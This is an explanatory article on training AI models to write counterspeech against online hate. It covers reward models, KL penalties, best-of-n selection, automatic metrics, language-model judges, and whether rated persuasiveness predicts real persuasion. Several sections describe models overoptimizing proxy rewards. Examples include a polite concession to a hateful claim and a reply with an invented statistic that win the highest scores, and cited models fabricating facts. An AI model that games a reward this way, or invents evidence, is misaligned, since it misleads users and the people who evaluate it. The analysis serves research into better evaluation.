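# Training AI to write counterspeech: rewards for persuasive text and effects on real audiences

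## What counterspeech is for, and how a reward can miss it

Counterspeech is a reply that opposes hateful speech without removing it. The idea owes much to American free-speech law, particularly to Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1927 that the remedy for bad speech is more speech when there is time for discussion. In *Counterspeech*, a review of the research, Buerger (2024) points out that neither Brandeis nor the platform executives who have since praised counterspeech cited any basis for this.

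Volunteers and campaign groups write counterspeech, and language models can now write it quickly and in any quantity. Developers can train such a model with a reward, a number that rates each reply, and for most generators that number depends only on the text. Whether this training reduces harm depends on who is harmed and how closely the reward tracks that harm.

International law has no universal definition of hate speech. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* gives the UN's working definition as communication that attacks a person or group, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of their religion, ethnicity, gender or another part of their identity.

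Definitions of counterspeech differ mainly in their requirements for tone. The survey *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (2024) reports that the most common definition in computing is non-aggressive feedback that uses credible evidence, factual arguments and alternative viewpoints. The Dangerous Speech Project, a research group, defines it as any direct response that seeks to undermine hateful or harmful speech, as quoted in The Future of Free Speech's *A toolkit on using counterspeech to tackle online hate speech*. A sarcastic put-down fits the second definition but probably not the first. A developer who uses the narrower definition as a training specification has decided to reward politeness and evidence before anyone has checked that they help.

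Neither definition requires the reply to work. Cepollaro, Lepoutre and Simpson (2023), in *Counterspeech*, say that counterspeech is "not a success term", because a reply counts as counterspeech if the speaker intends it to prevent harm, even if it makes things worse. Much of the computing literature calls the same thing "counter-narrative", though some writers use that word only for campaigns against violent extremism.

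In an invented example, a man comments under a local newspaper's story about a housing shortage, "Migrants take all the flats and none of them work." A woman replies, "Two of the nurses on my mother's ward are migrants, and they work nights. The waiting list was just as long ten years ago. What have you seen that makes you say this?" Three hundred people read both comments, including a nurse who moved to the town from abroad.

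### Author, bystanders and targets

The man is the author, the nurse is one of the targets (the members of the group he attacks), and the other readers are bystanders. The woman's reply could help any of them, but in different ways.

Counterspeech aimed at the author is meant to stop him from posting more comments of this kind, supporting other people's or, perhaps in the extreme case, committing violence offline. In *Considerations for Successful Counterspeech*, a guide based on exchanges on Twitter, Benesch, Ruths and colleagues treat an apology, a recantation or a deleted post as signs of success. But a person can do any of these without changing his mind. If someone warns the man that his employer reads the page, he may delete his comment while thinking of migrants exactly as before, and Benesch and colleagues acknowledge that such a person may carry on under a pseudonym or on a more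 obscure platform.

Most counterspeakers write for spectators rather than for the author of the hateful comment. The vast majority of the dozens interviewed for the Dangerous Speech Project's *Goals of Counterspeech* said they wanted to reach this audience, which is larger than the group posting hate and, they believe, more moderate. Some aim at the "movable middle", readers without strong beliefs on the topic. Others hope to embolden readers who already agree but have kept quiet. Buerger therefore calls counterspeech effective if it dissuades members of the audience from spreading vitriol themselves, or if it prompts more counterspeech. The harm here is that prejudice spreads and hateful comments become normal in the comment section.

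*Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024) describes how hateful posts can leave their targets fearful and in doubt of their physical safety. A reply can show them that they are not alone. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron holds that the central harm of hate speech is that it undermines its targets' assurance of their standing in society. Cepollaro and colleagues observe that, if he is right, a reply to hate speech succeeds mainly by reassuring the targets. The woman's answer might reassure the nurse even if the man went on to post ten more comments, but a researcher who counted only his comments would record a failure.

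These aims can conflict. Cepollaro and colleagues distinguish harm that comes from false information from harm that comes from negative feeling, and point out that a correction may remove a false belief without reducing the stigma. The fact about the waiting list may persuade a bystander that migrants did not cause the shortage without changing how that bystander feels about living next door to one. A joke at the man's expense might cheer the nurse but harden the man's views. Replies therefore can't be ranked from best to worst until somebody decides whose harm counts and for how much. A reward ranks them by giving each a single number, so it implies such a decision even if the developer never considered the question.

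### From text to harm

Between the words of a reply and any reduction in harm lies a chain of five links.

| Link | What a researcher could measure in the housing exchange |
|---|---|
| Properties of the text | Whether the woman's reply is polite, on topic and factually right |
| Readers' ratings | How persuasive people, or a language model in their place, judge the reply to be |
| Beliefs and attitudes | Whether people who saw the reply think differently about migrants from people who did not |
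| Behaviour | Whether the man posts less, and whether bystanders join him or answer him |
| Harm | Whether the nurse feels safe in the town, and whether people there treat her decently |

Each kind of evidence about counterspeech measures one or two of these links. Work on text generators mostly measures properties of the text and readers' ratings. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) calls this "intrinsic" evaluation, meaning that it assesses replies independently of their downstream effects. Rogers, in *Automatically Generating Counter-Speech*, likewise finds that most studies of machine-written counterspeech evaluate only the quality of the writing. Persuasion experiments measure beliefs and attitudes, usually with a survey. Field trials, in which researchers send replies to real accounts, measure behaviour. Records of past conversations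 also measure behaviour, but without an experiment's controls.

Harm is the hardest of the five to observe. Cepollaro and colleagues note that studies tend to count hateful posts instead of finding out whether targets feel reassured, and they insist that any such proxy must have a real, not just conjectured, connection to the harm. Ease of study was also part of why Benesch and colleagues focused on the people who write hateful posts, though they grant that the effects on audiences may matter more.

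Perceived effectiveness is how persuasive raters think a message is or would be. Actual effectiveness is how much the message changes attitudes or behaviour, compared with not receiving it. A question that measures the first can sound as if it measures the second. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) asked participants whether a response "would persuade the author of the toxic post" to return to the conversation in a civil manner. Their answers measure perceived effectiveness, because they are predictions about how a stranger would behave. In *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech*, Schmidt and Koch (2026) had participants rate replies for empathy and persuasiveness, among other things, and treated the scores as perceived qualities of the writing, not as measures of real-world effect.

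The chain also doesn't always run in order. The man may stop posting out of embarrassment without changing his beliefs. Likes and shares, which Chung and colleagues class as "social impact" measures, are a kind of behaviour, but they are responses to the reply. A like from someone who already agreed with the woman gives a researcher little information about prejudice.

### Training a model on a reward

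The standard method starts with a language model that already writes fluent replies. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the remaining steps. Developers collect people's judgments about which of two texts is better and use them to train a reward model, which assigns a score to a text. The language model then generates several replies to a post, the reward model scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more probable and low-scoring ones less so. This loop repeats over thousands of posts.

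In the standard setup, the episode ends with the reply, so the man's reaction to the woman's answer, or the nurse's, cannot affect the score unless the reward model includes a prediction of it.

Suppose the reward model scores politeness from 0 to 1, and the language model produces three candidate replies to the housing post. The woman's reply scores 0.7. A reply that calls the man an idiot scores 0.1. A third reply, "Thank you for sharing your thoughts, let's all be kind to one another!", scores 0.9. Training will favour the third reply, even though it doesn't address the claim about migrants. The politeness score is a proxy reward, which developers compute from something easier to measure than the outcome they want. An outcome-grounded reward would instead be based on measured changes in what people believe, do or suffer.

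Left alone, the algorithm might drive the model to write the thank-you message under every post. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

R = r − β·KL

Here r is the reward model's score and R is the quantity that training maximises. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. It is the average, over replies the trained model writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. The number β sets how strongly training penalises this divergence, so a larger β keeps the model closer to the starting model but leaves it less room to raise r.

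Suppose the starting model wrote the thank-you message one time in a hundred and the trained model writes it one time in ten. The ratio is 10, and its natural logarithm is about 2.3. With β at 0.1, the penalty for that message is 0.23, which lowers its reward from 0.9 to 0.67. The woman's reply keeps its full reward of 0.7 if the model still writes it as often as it did at the start, so training now gains more by shifting towards that reply. The penalty helps here only by limiting how far the trained model moves from the starting model. It doesn't depend on what a reply says about migrants, nurses or prejudice, and if the starting model wrote bland replies, the penalty would keep the trained model close to those.

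### Best-of-n selection and overoptimization

A developer can also use a reward model without further training. In best-of-n selection, the language model generates n replies, the reward model scores them, and the system sends the one with the highest score. The replies sent therefore differ in distribution from the model's ordinary ones. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) calculate this difference as a KL divergence, using the formula KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. The KL is about 0.6 when the system chooses from 4 replies and about 5.9 when it chooses from 1,000.

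Both methods raise the score, but Gao and colleagues use a simple model to show why the outcome need not improve as much. In the model, the score is a reply's true value plus random noise. Choosing high-scoring replies therefore selects partly for value and partly for noise, in proportion to the variance of each. If the variances are equal, a reply that scores 2 points above average has a true value that is, on average, 1 point above average. If the noise has nine times the variance of the true value, that gain falls to 0.2 points.

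In that model the true value still rises, but more slowly than the score. Overoptimization, which is worse, means pushing a proxy so far that its score keeps rising while the desired outcome stalls or falls. It happens when the highest scores come from something useless or harmful. With the politeness score, the top-scoring reply of 4 might be courteous and still disagree with the man, while the top-scoring reply of 1,000 might be so courteous that it concedes his point about the flats and is no longer counterspeech.

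For best-of-n selection, Gao and colleagues describe the true reward with the curve d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constant a sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and b sets how quickly the gains shrink as d grows. The true reward peaks at d = a/(2b), and selecting more strongly than that lowers it. They could draw this curve because they used a second, larger reward model as the true reward, and it could score any reply on demand. Nobody has an equivalent for harm, so to find the peak for a counterspeech reward, researchers would have to send real people replies selected at different strengths and measure what changed.

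Collecting more ratings brings diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the KL divergence from the starting model that developers allow or the logarithm of the number of comparisons behind the reward model, whichever is smaller. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, which raises the ceiling by about 40 percent. The proof also assumes that annotators compare replies, however noisily, on the quality that matters. If sounding persuasive and reducing harm are different, a million judgements of which reply sounds more persuasive would not meet that assumption.

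### Measuring an effect on people

To find out whether a reply changes anyone, researchers have to compare people who received it with people who did not. Observing the same person before and after the reply is not enough, because people tend to reply when someone is at their worst, and that person would probably have calmed down by the following week anyway.

Random assignment solves this. Researchers might take 2,000 accounts that have each posted something hateful, pick 1,000 at random to receive a reply, and leave the other 1,000 alone. Randomization makes the two groups alike on average, even in traits researchers can't measure, such as temper, so a later difference between them larger than chance would produce comes from the replies. If the accounts without a reply average 4.0 hateful posts over the next month and those with one average 3.6, the estimated treatment effect is −0.4 posts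 per account. If the replies had instead increased hateful posts, researchers would call this a backfire, an effect opposite to the one intended. An average decrease can also hide a backfire, since some accounts may have posted more while a larger number posted less.

Not everyone who is sent a reply will read it. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 had already abandoned their accounts. Intention-to-treat analysis still counts them, because it keeps every account in the group it was randomly assigned to. Dropping them would leave 800 more active users to compare with all 1,000 in the other group, so the groups would differ in more than whether they were sent replies. The resulting −0.4 is the effect of sending replies. If the replies had no effect on the 200 who never saw them, the effect on the 800 who did was −0.5.

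Studies measure different things, from slurs to points on an attitude scale, so researchers often express effects in standard deviations (SD) to compare them. The standard deviation measures how much people differ on an outcome. If the number of hateful posts people write each month has a standard deviation of 4, a drop of 0.4 posts is an effect of −0.1 SD. If people rate their warmth towards migrants from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20, a gain of 2 points is 0.1 SD. For an outcome with a bell-shaped distribution, a gain of 0.1 SD would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile.

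## How counterspeech generators are trained and scored

Most counterspeech generators learn from collections of hateful posts paired with replies. Developers then test the generators on other pairs from the same collections.

CONAN, from 2019, was the first such collection with replies by experts. It covers Islamophobia in English, French and Italian, and has 4,078 original pairs, or 14,988 with translations and paraphrases (Damo, Cabrio and Villata, 2025, *Effectiveness of Counter-Speech against Abusive Content*). MultiCONAN, which Schmidt and Koch used in their writing tool, has 5,003 pairs about eight categories of target, including migrants, women and disabled people. A third benchmark, by Qian and colleagues, starts from real conversations on Reddit and on Gab, a lightly moderated social network. In all these collections, people wrote the replies for the dataset or corrected machine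 drafts. The people who posted the hateful messages never answered these replies, so nobody knows whether the replies work.

### What the automatic measures compute

Some automatic measures compare a generated reply with a reference reply from the dataset. Others use a classifier, a model trained to recognise some property of a text. A bad answer to the housing comment could score well on either kind of measure.

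| Measure | What it computes | A bad reply that would score well |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Share of the reply's short word sequences that also occur in the reference, with a penalty for brevity | The reference with "never" inserted |
| ROUGE | Share of the reference's words or sequences that the reply reproduces, often balanced against the reply's length | The reference followed by "but that proves nothing" |
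| METEOR | Word matches that include stems and synonyms, with a penalty for scrambled order | A close paraphrase that reverses the point |
| BERTScore | Similarity between the words of the two texts in context, calculated from a language model's internal vectors | A reply on the same subject that takes the man's side |
| Toxicity classifier | How rude or abusive the text is likely to seem | Courteous agreement that migrants don't work |
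| Stance classifier | Whether the text supports or opposes a claim | A flat denial with no reason behind it |
| Argument-quality classifier | How clear and well argued the text is | A well-written case for evicting migrants |

Suppose the reference is the woman's first sentence, "Two of the nurses on my mother's ward are migrants, and they work nights." If a model changes the ending to "they never work nights," the sentence supports the man but still gets a ROUGE-1 score of 0.97. ROUGE-1 combines the share of the reference's words that appear in the reply (14 of 14) with the share of the reply's words that appear in the reference (14 of 15). The reply "My brother-in-law moved here from Romania and drives a bus six days a week" answers him about as well as the reference does, but it scores 0.14 because the two share only "my" and "and."

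The problem also occurs with real output. In *CSEval*, Hengle, Kumar and colleagues (2025) show two replies that GPT-3.5 wrote to an Islamophobic post. One refuted the stereotype behind the post, but every overlap measure scored the other higher. The researchers also collected expert ratings of 7,926 generated replies, and none of the existing automatic measures they tested tracked those ratings reliably.

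### A reward built from three classifiers

Developers can use classifiers to score whatever a model writes during training because classifiers, unlike overlap measures, don't need a reference reply for every post. *Intent-conditioned and Non-toxic Counterspeech Generation using Multi-Task Instruction Tuning with RLAIF* (Hengle, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called CoARL that works this way. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which models supply the reward instead of people. CoARL is now a historical example because it adapts FLAN-T5, an older open model from Google, and its main competitors included GPT-3.5.

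The team first assembled 3,488 hateful statements, each with four replies written with different intents (informative, questioning, denouncing and positive). They told the annotators who wrote the replies to avoid aggressive language. They also wanted longer replies than in an earlier version of the dataset, because they thought longer answers were more comprehensive. The average length rose from about 26 to about 41 tokens (words or pieces of words). The data was therefore already skewed toward long, polite replies before anyone defined a reward.

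Training had three phases. In the first, the model learned to explain hateful statements, including whom they target, what they imply and how the target might feel. In the second, the team froze those weights and trained a small set of additional ones to write a reply with a requested intent. The third phase used reinforcement learning with this reward:

r = ⅓ · [(1 − PC)/2 + AQ + (1 − T)]

PC, for "pro-con", is a stance score from −1 (the reply opposes the hateful statement) to 1 (it supports it). The first term rescales it so that full opposition earns 1. AQ is argument quality and T is toxicity, both from 0 to 1. The stance classifier was trained on about 400,000 labelled arguments and the quality model on about 27,000 rated ones. Neither set consisted of replies to hate speech. The quality and toxicity terms depend only on the reply, not on the hateful statement it answers.

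With invented scores, four answers to the housing comment might compare as follows.

| Reply | Stance term | Quality term | Non-toxicity term | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman's reply about the nurses | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| "Rubbish. My migrant neighbours work harder than you, you idiot." | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| "You raise a fair point. Housing should go first to those who contribute." | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
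| "Official figures show that 94 percent of migrants here work and that they hold 2 percent of flats." (made up) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Because the reward is an average, a reply's politeness can offset its agreement with the man, so the polite concession scores higher than the angry rebuttal. The reply with the made-up statistic scores highest because no term in the reward measures whether a reply is true.

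*Debunking with Dialogue?* (Lisker, Gottschalk and Mihaljević, 2025) found that GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral frequently made up facts, sources or figures when prompted to answer conspiracy theories. These models are no longer current, but a better model would not close the gap in the reward. That gap matters because relevant counterevidence seems to be the main reason conversations with AI reduce conspiracy beliefs, according to *Just the Facts* (2026).

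The CoARL team trained the model to raise the reward using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model. They also subtracted a KL penalty from the reward for drifting from the second-phase model.

Reinforcement learning lowered the average toxicity of test replies from 0.101 to 0.067. Argument quality rose from 0.815 to 0.824, and the stance score moved from −0.112 to −0.130, still close to neutral. Putting these averages into the reward formula gives an increase from 0.757 to 0.774, about two-thirds of it from lower toxicity. The team measured these changes with the same kinds of classifier that had supplied the reward, so the results show that training succeeded in optimizing the reward but are weak evidence that the replies became better counterspeech.

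The classifiers also seem poorly suited to the task. The stance classifier was trained on debate arguments and probably misjudges replies to abuse. It gave GPT-3.5, prompted without examples, an average score of +0.118, which would mean that the model's replies leaned towards the hateful statements.

Thirty-five evaluators from computing and social science also ranked a sample of the replies. They found CoARL's arguments more convincing than those of the version without reinforcement learning in 81 percent of comparisons, and more convincing than GPT-3.5's in 62 percent. This is better evidence than the classifier scores, but it contradicts them, since the quality classifier had rated GPT-3.5 above CoARL (0.914 against 0.824). Hengle and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics don't fully match human perception and that the system doesn't account for escalation after a reply.

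Later work has tried to address truth, which earlier methods neglected. F2RL (Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses reinforcement learning to reward factuality and faithfulness. *Counter with Evidence!* (2026) proposes a multi-agent framework for evidence-based replies. A factuality reward should make replies with invented statistics rank lower, although a true reply can still fail to persuade anyone.

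The training algorithms have also changed. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains on pairs of replies with the better one marked. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several replies to the same post and favours those that score above the group's average. Neither method changes what the scores or preferences measure. In *What Makes Good Counterspeech?*, Zheng, Ross and Magdy (2023) had participants rate replies from three kinds of generator, and found that a reply's quality predicted whether people preferred it, but its perceived effectiveness did not. A model trained on such preferences would learn to write replies people like, which may have little to do with what they think would work.

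### Language models as judges

A developer can also use a language model to score replies. In *A LLM-Based Ranking Method for the Evaluation of Automatic Counter-Narrative Generation*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2024) had a judge model compare replies two at a time in tournaments on CONAN, then correlated the resulting ranking with human preferences. They instructed the judge to assess the quality of each answer to the request for "a brief counter-narrative", but did not mention whether it might change a reader's mind.

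*CSEval* rates replies from 1 to 5 on relevance, coherence and aggressiveness, and from 1 to 3 on "suitableness", meaning whether someone could use the reply without editing it. Five experts supplied the human scores. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.47 in a first round and 0.68 in a second. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The experts disagreed most about suitableness, the only one of the four measures that considers a reply's potential impact on the listener.

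To build a judge, the team had a language model draft step-by-step scoring instructions and kept the drafts whose scores correlated best with the experts'. They then showed the model the cases where its scores differed most from the experts' and had it revise the instructions. The resulting judge matched the experts better than overlap measures did. But it also reproduces the experts' assumptions. The guidelines define a less aggressive reply as "hence more effective", so a judge that learns them perfectly will rate milder replies as more effective whether or not they do more good.

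Damo and colleagues similarly define effectiveness by six properties of the text, namely clarity, evidence, rebuttal, fairness, emotional appeal and adaptation to the audience. A reply earns the top mark for evidence if it contains several pieces of supporting information, but the guidelines don't require that information to be true. Expert replies averaged 1.62 and Twitter users' replies 1.34, so the researchers conclude that the experts' replies are more effective. These scores show only that experts write more clearly and politely and cite more evidence.

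Their classifier reached an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.96 on a mixture of both sources. When they trained it on one source and tested it on the other, the best average was 0.66. A reward model with this weakness might work on a benchmark but score text inaccurately on a platform where people write differently. The study leaves validation with human users to future work.

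A judge that gets some replies wrong can still be good enough for some purposes. In *Validating Automatic Evaluation of Controllable Counterspeech Generation*, Zheng, Ross and Magdy (2026) tested whether classifiers could rank six language models by how well the models followed instructions to use a given strategy, such as citing facts or denouncing the hate. Two experts labelled a sample of the output to produce a human ranking. The researchers compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of models is in the same order in both rankings, −1 if every pair is reversed, and 0 if as many pairs agree as are reversed.

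Tau was 0.97 for denouncing and 0.87 for both factual replies and accusations of hypocrisy. Six models form 15 pairs, so 0.87 means that one pair was in the wrong order. The correlations for empathy and for stance towards the post's author were not statistically significant. The usual accuracy tests would not have predicted these results. The hypocrisy classifier ranked the models well despite having the lowest F1 score of the five (0.64), while the empathy classifier scored 0.81 but did not rank them well, which matters for developers who want to reward empathy. Even a perfect ranking would show only which model denounces when told to, not whether denouncing helps.

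### When automatic scores and people disagree

Cima, Miaschi and colleagues tested automatic measures on a larger scale in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*. They used 128 toxic comments from five Reddit communities about US politics. Obscenity and insults were the most common kinds of toxicity, so many of the comments fall outside the UN's definition of hate speech.

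An open model, LLaMA2-13B, answered each comment in 36 configurations, producing 4,608 replies. Some configurations added the preceding comments or the author's posting history to the prompt. Others used a version of the model further trained on MultiCONAN, the Reddit benchmark or ordinary political exchanges from Reddit. The team scored all the replies automatically, and poor replies can score well on some of the measures. They measured relevance by word overlap with the toxic comment, so a reply that repeats the insult counts as relevant. They judged adaptation to context by how much a reply differed from the unmodified model's, so nonsense would also count as adapted.

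The researchers used the automatic ranking to pick the best and worst configurations of each of three types (those that used the conversation, the commenter's history, or both). They added the unmodified model, then showed 20 typical replies from each of the seven to about 4,800 crowd workers. Half the workers saw only the comment and the reply. The others also saw some of the conversation and a summary of the commenter's posting history.

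Workers who saw no context, at least, rated replies as more adequate and more likely to persuade the author than the unmodified model's when the prompt included the preceding comments and the author's history. Workers who did see the context rated replies as significantly more likely to persuade the author when only the preceding comments were added. All four configurations with extra training scored worse than the unmodified model on nearly every measure, though their replies seemed less machine-made.

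The automatic ranking did not predict these results. The seven configurations form 21 pairs, and Kendall's tau reflects how many of these pairs the two rankings order the same way and how many they order differently.

| Rankings compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| The two groups of crowd workers | 0.62 | 17 of 21 |
| Automatic (ROUGE) and workers without context | −0.05 | 10 of 21 |
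| Automatic (ROUGE) and workers with context | −0.43 | 6 of 21 |
| Automatic (BERTScore) and workers with context | −0.71 | 3 of 21 |

Seven configurations, chosen partly because they were extremes of the automatic ranking, are too few to show that such indicators generally favour worse configurations, but a developer who had picked the top one would have picked badly. One highly ranked configuration combined both kinds of context with training on MultiCONAN and political Reddit. Cima and colleagues found that 91 percent of its replies contained no sign of a moderator's intervention, such as an appeal to a norm or a request to the author, and about 9 percent were toxic. It answered a comment about the political slogan "red tide" with "I think it's more about the color than anything else," which a toxicity filter would let through.

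Whether all such replies are failures depends on their purpose. Much of the change came from MultiCONAN, whose replies rebut a claim without addressing the person who made it. That could suit bystanders well. But the team had told the model to act as a moderator, and the unmodified model wrote long, formulaic messages, 90 percent of which contained at least one stock moderation phrase. The workers seem to have favoured that recognisable style, even though they also found these replies the most artificial.

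Workers guessed whether a reply would persuade the author and whether it "would steer the overall conversation back to civil discourse". Older workers gave somewhat lower ratings on both questions, so a reward based on these scores would depend partly on who rated the replies.

Individual workers hardly agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.004). With thousands of workers, an average can still separate one configuration from another because individual differences cancel out. A reward model's task is harder because it has to identify the better of several replies to the same post. The data were little help with this, since the features of a moderator's manner that tracked average adequacy across the seven configurations did not explain which replies within a configuration people rated highly.

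### Replies that people write with AI help

Some researchers prefer to have the model help a person answer hate rather than reply alone. Li, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration*, ran a randomized trial in which 550 people answered posts sceptical of COVID-19 vaccines. Some wrote alone, and the others had one of three kinds of help from Google's Gemini. The writers then rated how effective their own replies were. Those with help gave average ratings between 5.98 and 6.16 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.69 for those who wrote alone, but they felt that the tone was less their own. Writers gave higher ratings to replies that were longer, more complex or had more factual claims.

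The paper argues that AI help could lead more people to speak up, because writers who thought their reply was effective were more willing to post it. The randomized comparison doesn't support this, since people with AI help were no more willing to post than people without it. The correlation could instead reflect confident people giving high ratings to both their reply's effectiveness and their willingness to post. The main analysis also left out 31 people who had AI help available but didn't use it, which makes the groups less comparable than they would be in an intention-to-treat analysis. The study did not measure how the replies affected readers, and vaccine scepticism may call for different replies than hatred does.

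Schmidt and Koch had other people rate the replies, but on a much smaller scale. Ten participants answered three hateful posts unaided and then answered the same posts with a writing tool in their browser. With the tool, their peers' average rating rose from 3.11 to 3.98 out of 5 for empathy and from 3.29 to 3.60 for persuasiveness. Practice could explain some of the increase, since everyone used the tool second. Agreement among the raters was also low (alpha between −0.02 and 0.31). Replies took longer with the tool, averaging 3.88 minutes instead of 2.52.

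The interviews are more informative than the scores. The tool's instructions prioritised empathy over the user's request, and some participants, particularly members of the groups under attack, disliked expressing sympathy for the person who wrote the post. One responded to the stock phrase "I understand where you're coming from" with "No, I don't understand." A reward for empathy would score a reply higher for including that phrase. *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?* (2026) drew on a review of 74 computing studies of counterspeech and work with five organisations that deal with online gender-based violence. It found a growing disconnect between the research and the needs of the communities that online abuse affects most.

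Scoring text can still filter out insults, replies to the wrong subject and, with a fact-checking step, invented statistics. Choosing among the replies that pass depends on how each would affect a reader, and none of these studies measured that by sending replies to people. As of 2024, *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* found only one study of generated counterspeech that focused on evaluation beyond the text itself.

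## Do ratings of persuasiveness predict persuasion?

Health campaigners draft more advertisements than they can afford to broadcast, and often choose among them by asking people how convincing each one is. This assumes that the messages people rate as more persuasive will persuade more. Developers who train a model on people's preferences between replies make the same assumption, as did Cima and colleagues when they relied on crowd workers' ratings. Health communication researchers have compared such ratings with measured outcomes.

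Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher at Northwestern University, reviewed 151 pairs of messages in 2018. For each pair, researchers had collected ratings of persuasiveness and a measure of actual persuasion, such as attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58 percent of the pairs, which is not significantly different from chance. Across 35 studies, the average rank correlation between messages' ratings and their effects was −0.05, effectively zero.

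These figures are too uncertain to show that ratings are worthless. With 151 pairs, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 50 to 66 percent. The outcomes are also noisy. If two advertisements really differ by 0.1 SD and 100 people see each, the experiment will rank them correctly only about 76 percent of the time, so even a perfect judge would seem to be wrong about 24 percent of the time. Still, a campaigner who chose advertisements by their ratings would have done little better than one who chose at random.

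### Correlations across people and across messages

Other reviews seem to contradict this. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (Dillard, Weber and Vail, 2007) found an average correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude across 40 cases, after correcting for imprecise measurement. A later meta-analysis of six studies that followed people over time found that ratings of anti-smoking messages correlated at 0.26 with intentions to quit and at 0.20 with quitting behaviour.

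But these are correlations across people. They mean that someone who rates a message highly is more likely to hold the attitude it recommends, or to quit smoking later. O'Keefe's 58 percent comes from comparing messages. He showed that comparing people and comparing messages can give opposite results, using an invented example in which four people see each of three messages.

| Message | Ratings from its four readers | Persuasion scores of the same readers | Average rating | Average persuasion |
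|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52, 62, 72, 82 | 48, 58, 68, 78 | 67 | 63 |
| B | 50, 60, 70, 80 | 50, 60, 70, 80 | 65 | 65 |
| C | 48, 58, 68, 78 | 52, 62, 72, 82 | 63 | 67 |

Ratings and persuasion correlate at 0.96 across the twelve people, but the message with the highest average rating persuades least, and the one with the lowest average rating persuades most.

The correlation is based on a sum of twelve products, one for each person. Each product is the person's distance from the average rating times their distance from the average persuasion score. Differences among readers of the same message contribute +1,500 to the sum, and differences between the messages contribute −32. Dividing the total of 1,468 by 1,532, the value it would have if ratings and persuasion were perfectly correlated, gives 0.96. The ratings put the messages in exactly the wrong order, but the messages differ so much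 less than the people do that this barely lowers the correlation.

Real people also differ widely before they see any message, and O'Keefe suggests that ratings may partly measure how ready someone is to change. A smoker who has already set a date for quitting finds an anti-smoking advertisement convincing, while a committed smoker finds it stupid. Six months later the first smoker is more likely to have quit, even if the advertisement affected neither of them. In the housing exchange, a bystander who already likes migrants would probably rate the woman's reply as persuasive and then report warm feelings towards migrants, while a hostile bystander would do neither. Ratings and attitudes would then be clearly correlated even if the reply had changed nobody's mind.

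A reward model has to rank replies to the same post, so it needs the correlation across messages. The usual kind gives the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies. Only the difference between the scores matters. If a rater's sympathy for migrants adds the same amount to both, it cancels out, and with it goes much of what makes ratings predict attitudes across people.

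Even a correlation across messages can mislead if the messages answer different posts. Readers may be easier to persuade on housing than on religion. A model that had learned this would predict effects fairly well across a mixed collection, but that knowledge would not help it choose between two replies about housing.

### The case for ratings

Joseph Cappella, Seth Noar, Kevin Davis and others answered O'Keefe's review in 2018. Cappella defended ratings as a reliable, valid and efficient measure of persuasiveness. Davis and a co-author argued for using ratings in planning by pointing to public health campaigns that had worked in the real world. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a campaign can succeed even if the advertisements its planners rejected would have done just as well.

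A stronger objection is that researchers measure perceived effectiveness in different ways. Some ask for "message perceptions", such as whether an advertisement is convincing, informative or powerful. Others ask for "effects perceptions", or how the advertisement affects the person answering, as in "This message discourages me from wanting to smoke." If effects perceptions predict persuasion and message perceptions don't, a review that mixes the two will underrate effects perceptions.

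Baig, Noar and colleagues (2021), in *Incremental criterion validity of message perceptions and effects perceptions*, compared the two kinds of rating among 703 smokers who had carried messages on their cigarette packs for three weeks. When both were in the same statistical model, message perceptions were associated with how much attention people paid to the labels, and effects perceptions with quitting behaviours, such as stubbing out a cigarette early. But these are again correlations across people, and the smokers gave their ratings and reported their behaviour at the same visit. Trying to quit may therefore have made people more likely to agree that the message discouraged smoking.

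Noar, Rohde and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Actual and Perceived Effectiveness of E-Cigarette Prevention Advertisements among Adolescents*, randomly assigned 543 teenagers to watch either two vaping prevention advertisements from *The Real Cost*, a US Food and Drug Administration campaign, or two informational videos from the Mayo Clinic, a US medical centre. The advertisements were rated higher on both kinds of rating, and they were also more persuasive, producing stronger beliefs about the harms of vaping, more negative attitudes towards it and lower intentions to vape. This was an easy test, though, since the researchers had chosen the Mayo Clinic videos partly because they expected them to do worse.

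The teenagers' effects perceptions predicted all three outcomes. Message perceptions added nothing to the prediction of risk beliefs once the model included both. Among teenagers who reported the same effect on themselves, those who found the advertisements more convincing and powerful tended to have a slightly more favourable attitude towards vaping. A reward model trained on answers to "which reply is more convincing?" would learn from the type of rating that was the weaker predictor here.

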